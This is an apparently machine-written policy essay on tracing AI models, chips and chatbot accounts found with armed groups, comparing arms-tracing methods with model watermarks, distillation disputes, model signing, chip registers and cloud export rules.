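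A developer can plant a watermark in the model itself, for example by training it to give a strange answer to a secret question. If a recovered model gives the same answer, it almost certainly derives from the marked one. However, Kuditipudi and colleagues cite research showing that further training often destroys watermarks.

Other watermarks are in the text a model writes. A program slightly changes how the model chooses words, and someone who knows the rule can later detect the pattern. This suits hosted models, because the provider controls the program. Users of an open-weight model run the program themselves and can leave the watermark out. A text watermark could therefore help identify a hosted chatbot that wrote a group's propaganda, but its absence would not rule out any open-weight model.

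A planted mark can also be false, like the Russian letters on the Chinese rifles. If the secret question leaks, another developer could train its own model to give the same answer. Investigators should therefore also compare the models' weights when they have them.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. The student learns to imitate the teacher's answers but does not receive its weights, so researchers disagree about whether it counts as a descendant. Zhu and colleagues treat a student that started from its own random weights as independent of its teacher. Zhang and colleagues include distillation among the ways a related model can arise. Two tests could therefore give opposite results for the same pair of models, with each result correct under that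 test's definition.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the models that Hu and colleagues tested, draws on the work of two companies. The Chinese company DeepSeek took the weights of Qwen, a model from the technology company Alibaba, and trained them further on answers from its own larger model, R1. Comparing weights should lead an investigator to Alibaba, but the way the model reasons comes largely from DeepSeek. Naming only one company would give a misleading account of the model's origin.

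DeepSeek announced what it had done in this case, but American companies have also accused Chinese developers of distilling their models in secret. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in 2025, after the success of R1, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). On 12 February 2026, OpenAI complained about DeepSeek and others in a letter to a US House committee. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

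In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign. American agencies accused six Chinese companies in September, and at the end of that month OpenAI accused Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). By late October, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

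Anthropic's published case depends on account records, not on tests of the resulting models. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) lists the evidence as network addresses, other data about the requests, patterns of behaviour and reports from other companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* adds that a single network controlled more than 20,000 accounts, and that MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude model's release. If Anthropic's records are accurate, this behaviour is unlikely to have come from ordinary customers.

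The account records are much weaker evidence of how much the Chinese models derive from Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, less than 1 per cent of the total. But a few well-chosen answers may improve a model a lot, and a developer may use only a few of the millions it collects. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

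Testing the models themselves for signs of distillation would be difficult. In its February letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI described methods that mix machine-written training text with large-scale data cleaning and further training on preferred answers. After this process, little of the teacher model's wording may remain. Similar wording would not prove distillation either, because people publish chatbots' answers widely online and a new model can learn from them.

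A developer can also buy other people's conversations with a chatbot. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to stop than direct collection. The buyer would need no account with the chatbot's provider, whose records would show only its ordinary customers.

Both sides have interests in the dispute. Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, reports that Anthropic presented the campaigns as an argument for American controls on chip exports, which it had long supported. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report that Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress and said distillation was common in the industry. Anthropic agrees that distillation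 is common, but its complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service, which Tian's reply doesn't address.

If investigators found one of Moonshot's open-weight models on an armed group's computer, the developer would be Moonshot, which trained and published the weights. This would be true even if Moonshot had trained the model on Claude's answers, as it has been accused of doing. Anthropic's position would then resemble that of the Russian designers of the Kornet missile, which Iran copied as the Dehlavieh. Even if the model answered like Claude, Anthropic would probably have no account records for the group, because the group wouldn't have needed an Anthropic account to use it.

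## Which methods of arms tracing carry over to AI, and what would they need?

Most methods of arms tracing can work for AI chips and for accounts on hosted models, but they largely fail for model files. A rifle has its own serial number and can be in only one place, whereas anyone can copy a model file without its owner losing it, and every copy is the same. Nobody appears to have tried these methods systematically on AI captured from an armed group, so the comparison below is inferred from how each method works.

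| Method | What it relies on | Model file | Chip or device | Account on a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and trace requests | One holder at a time, with records | Identifies the developer only | Works if sellers kept records | Works, often in one step |
| Serial clusters | Numbers in order, consignments kept together | Fails | Works if the maker numbers in order | Shared cards or phones can replace numbers |
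| Counts by type and year | Items that cost money and run out | Only the release date helps | Works with a comparison group | Works, but only the provider can count |
| Missing marks | Removal that takes effort and leaves traces | Nearly worthless | Works | Does not apply |
| Component tracing | Parts with separate makers and dates | Works in part | Works | Does not apply |

### Marks, clusters and counts

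A trace request works because each holder of a rifle gave it up when passing it on, so there is always one next holder to ask about. A model file has no single sequence of holders, because a customer who gives a friend a copy still has the file, and thousands of people may hold it on the same day.

AI accounts are easier to trace than rifles in one respect, because investigators may need to contact only the provider instead of a factory, an exporter and a ministry. But the trace still ends with whoever opened the account, who may have shared or sold it.

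Chips resemble rifles more closely. Most makers already give their AI chips serial numbers, according to *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a body to coordinate the governance of computing power. Nvidia, the leading maker, says it tracks all transactions in its chips, including second-hand sales (Maruccia, 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). If so, a request to Nvidia could yield more information than most requests to rifle factories. But Nvidia made this claim in response to charges that four people had smuggled hundreds of its chips through a front company, and a sales record would not show that a buyer had lied.

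Bahadur's method of comparing serial numbers could work on the circuit boards in a group's drones, but not on identical files. If 30 captured drones had boards numbered within a few hundred of each other, somebody probably bought the boards together. That would be weaker evidence of a state arsenal than the rifles on the dhows, because a front company can order a carton of boards from a shop. Investigators would also have to check that the manufacturer numbers its boards in order, since some electronic identifiers are random. For hosted models, the nearest equivalent is a set of accounts that share a bank card, a phone or a network.

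Counting cartridges is useful because a group uses them up and has to find more, but a model file never runs out. If investigators find the same model on 30 laptops, a sponsor may have delivered 30 computers or one fighter may have passed round a memory stick. A model's release date is a good equivalent of the year on a headstamp. A group that had a model before its public release must have got it, directly or indirectly, from the developer, one of its partners or a thief.

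Access to a hosted model runs out unless the group keeps an account open and sometimes pays for it, so the group's accounts reflect its current sources, as its ammunition does. Only the provider can count these accounts, and it would need to compare them with other people's. If most phone users in north-eastern Nigeria prefer the same chatbot, its popularity among fighters there is not evidence of a sponsor.

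### Removed marks and components

Removing a serial number from a rifle takes tools and usually leaves a mark, whereas deleting the name and licence from a model's files takes seconds. People also often lose this information by accident when they convert a model to another format, so its absence is almost no evidence that someone tried to hide the model's origin. Even without it, investigators can usually identify the original developer by comparing the model's weights with those of known models.

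An altered model can be stronger evidence of a link between two groups than altered rifles are. If investigators find the same file in two countries and it was never published, the copies must have a common source, whereas matching damage to two rifles may be a coincidence. But one group may have given the file to the other without a sponsor being involved.

Investigators can trace the parts of an AI-equipped drone much as they trace those of a missile. They already follow AI chips through trade records. The non-profit C4ADS identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips that moved along Southeast Asian routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

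Software needs more care because a computer's owner can update one program years after getting the rest, so the newest component may give only the date of the last update. Like the labels on the Houthis' missile kits, the language of any setup notes or the address of an update server would probably reveal more about who prepared the computer than the names of the companies that wrote its programs.

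### A popular model and a military one

Two invented cases show how much the choice of model matters. In the first, investigators find a popular open-weight model on a group's laptop and want to know whether a state supplied it. Suppose 40 per cent of groups acting alone would have this model, compared with 50 per cent of groups with a state supplier. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25. An investigator who initially put the probability of state supply at 10 per cent should raise it to about 12 per cent.

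Better information about the state would not help much. Even if the state gives this model to every group it supports, the top number in the ratio is only 1, so the ratio is at most 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5. That would raise the probability from 10 per cent to only 22 per cent. The same limit applies to any common item, including a Kalashnikov.

In the second case, the laptop holds an unreleased model that an army developed to read data from its own reconnaissance drones, in a format it has never published. (A model trained to recognise that army's tanks would be very different evidence, because the army's enemies would want it most and could train it on public photographs.)

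| Explanation | Probability before the find | Chance of this find | Probability after the find |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state gave the group the model | 5% | 30% | 49% |
| Someone stole, captured or corruptly sold it | 5% | 30% | 49% |
| The group built its own, or the match is wrong | 90% | 0.05% | 1.5% |

The find is 0.3 ÷ 0.0005 = 600 times as likely if the state gave the group the model as it is under the last explanation. It is therefore very strong evidence that the army was the last lawful holder, but it doesn't distinguish deliberate supply from theft.

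Later versions could help show whether supply was deliberate. Suppose the laptop had also received three updates within weeks of the army's own units getting them. If this happens in 50 per cent of cases of deliberate supply but only 2 per cent of other cases, the probability of deliberate supply rises to about 96 per cent. The main alternative would then be that an officer kept selling copies.

Theft also deserves more weight as an explanation for models than for rifles, because copying a model leaves the original in place, while stolen rifles are missing from the arsenal. An army that denies supplying a model may not know that someone copied it.

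### Signed and individually marked files

Developers can already sign the models they publish. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced software for this in April as a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. By June, OpenSSF (2025) had a specification for it, with contributors from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, among others.

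Model-signing software hashes every file in a model and lists the hashes in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The developer signs the manifest, and anyone who downloads the model can recalculate the hashes and compare them with those listed. If the developer signs through a service called Sigstore, the service also records the signing in a public log that accepts new entries but no deletions, according to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*.

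A valid signature therefore shows who published a model, and the log shows that it existed by a certain date. The system protects users against tampered models. It does not identify who received a copy, and a missing signature means little because signing is voluntary.

A developer that gives a model to only a few customers, such as allied armies, could make tiny changes to the weights in each copy and record who received which version. Five changes, each either present or absent, would distinguish 32 recipients (2^5). If a copy turned up with an armed group, the record would identify the last lawful holder, as an import mark does.

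This is a suggestion, not an existing requirement, and it has weaknesses. Further training can erase the changes, and two recipients who compare their copies can find the differences and remove them. It also makes no sense for an open-weight model, which people pass on freely.

For a while, American export law covered some model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The licences would have created a list of lawful recipients. But the government never enforced the rule, and it removed the control on weights in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports.

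### A register of chips

A register of advanced chips is more practical than a register of files. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* counts fewer than two dozen factories that can make such chips, so a registrar could record each chip when it is made. *OHGOOD* advises including doubtful cases, because it is easier to take a chip off the register later than to find one that nobody registered.

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act. It would require exported AI chips to have a way of tracking their location or monitoring inventory, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Under the House version, the Commerce Department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and end user, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill, which had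 not yet passed.

The tracking method has been less settled. One draft on the House Rules Committee's website accepted on-site audits and company certificates as well as electronic checks. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed that the government first assess which methods could reliably verify what had happened to a chip.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an electronic check based on delay. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The time taken limits how far away it can be:

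greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Beijing. Relaying the signal would only add delay and make the chip seem further away. To make it seem closer, a smuggler would have to extract the secret key from the chip and use it on a machine near the server.

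Nvidia has started something similar without waiting for Congress. On 30 November 2026 it said that AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies chips' identity and location. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. However, TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a chip's location does not show who is using its computing power.

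That gap matters in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had "counted every one" of the chips there, but even a correct count could not show who had been renting them. Megaspeed denied any wrongdoing, but the Commerce Department put it on its list of restricted companies on 23 November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

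The larger problem in tracing AI held by armed groups is which chips a register would include. The Chip Security Act concerns the high-performance chips used in data centres, and *OHGOOD* also leaves some chips out to keep the register manageable. An armed group is much more likely to have the small computer inside a drone, and none of these plans would give investigators a record of who bought it.

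### Customer records at cloud companies

A US rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in restricted countries. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The restricted countries include China, Iran, Russia, Iraq, Lebanon and Libya.

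National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if the centre refuses to provide this information, the government presumes the exporter knew of a forbidden use. This avoids a weakness of the end-user certificate, which lets an exporter rely on a signed promise without asking further questions.

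For five countries with a higher risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, American-owned recipients can avoid the licence if the transactions appear in monthly reports. These reports must give the parties, destination, product, quantity and date. National Law Review's list of required details does not include serial numbers, so an investigator who has recovered a single chip might be unable to match it to a shipment.

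The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House passed that bill on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

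The Senate version covers users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Senator McCormick's office (2025). It applies to customers who rent machines directly but not to those who train a model on a managed platform, a gap that IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* urges senators to close. Another bill, US Congress' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would make cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities to find out whether certain foreign entities are training AI models in American data centres.

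Congress and the Commerce Department wrote these measures with Chinese AI companies in mind. An armed group could fall outside all of them without trying, because a fighter who asks a chatbot about explosives isn't training a model or renting chips.

### Records for tracing armed groups

Records meant for tracing armed groups would have to cover ordinary chatbot accounts. The scheme below is an inference from the arms cases, not a government proposal.

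Providers could keep basic account details, such as dates of use, phone number and payment method, for several years. Most of the first-hand information from Juelich's interviewees was about two years old when she published it, so records kept for only a few months would already have been deleted. Conversations are more sensitive, so providers could delete them much sooner unless an investigator asked them to preserve a particular account.

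Somebody would then have to send the requests. Conflict Armament Research's procedure, which includes a fixed time to answer, a right of reply and agreed wording, would be a reasonable model. A neutral body could also ask narrower questions than a police force would, such as whether the same customer paid for two access keys found with different groups. The provider could answer yes or no without naming anyone, and the body would learn whether the groups probably shared a source. *OHGOOD* is a plan for a coordinating body of this general kind, but its register would list chips rather than accounts.

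### Objections to tracing AI

Keeping records on every chatbot customer to identify a few fighters puts everyone else at risk. People ask chatbots about their health, marriages and politics, and a government could call its opponents an armed group and demand their names. The Digital Insider's *Congress pushes GPS tracking for every exported semiconductor* makes a similar complaint about chip tracking, arguing that the Chip Security Act would give the American government a real-time surveillance system. The complaint is weaker for chips, since a data centre's location doesn't reveal what any one person asked. Deleting chatbot records early and answering requests with only a yes or no would reduce the harm but not remove it, because someone would still have to judge whether each request was honest.

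Tracing would also burden companies and researchers. Cloud providers have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that computing power is not an export, and Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the bill could significantly disrupt their compliance work. Identity checks on people who download open-weight models would be worse, because a student in a sanctioned country could lose access while an armed group could get the same file from someone who already has it. The best response is to exempt open-weight models and mark only copies for restricted recipients, since investigators would lose little by doing so.

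Smugglers can remove marks or move them to other items. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers to China. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes camera images of workers using hair dryers to move serial number stickers from real servers to empty ones. The defendants allegedly set out the empty servers for inspectors after the real ones had left, according to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*.

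An electronic check would have exposed this trick, because an empty server has no chip to answer the signal. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would give attackers a new way into the chips. *The Chip Security Act*, from the bill's supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, responds that the bill does not require a kill switch or anything else that hinders how a chip works. That addresses the fear of remote shutdown, but attackers could still exploit a badly written location check.

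Model files have no comparable protection, and a determined holder can probably strip any mark from them. Marks can still be useful because many holders don't bother to remove them. Most of the weapons recovered in Bahrain, for example, still had their marks.

False accusation is a greater danger with AI than with weapons, because a forger can put one stolen copy of a state's model on any number of captured laptops, whereas to frame the state with rifles he would need to obtain its rifles. A government at war with the armed group usually gets the laptops first, and it may have a reason to blame the group's suspected sponsor. Investigators can guard against tampering by copying the disk and publishing its hash as soon as they get access, but this does not rule out tampering before then. Before naming anyone, they would also need independent records, like those that Hugging Face and OpenAI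 compared.

The states most likely to supply an armed group are also the least likely to answer questions about it. Conflict Armament Research received replies to only 40 per cent of its requests about weapons, and a government that runs a model on its own computers can refuse to answer. Investigators can sometimes get the information from a third party instead. Despite Iran's denials, Belarus confirmed where it had sent the telescopic sights found on the dhow. For AI, the third party might be a chip maker, a payment company or the business that rented out the server. But if a state developed its own model and delivered it on a memory stick, there may be no third party to ask.
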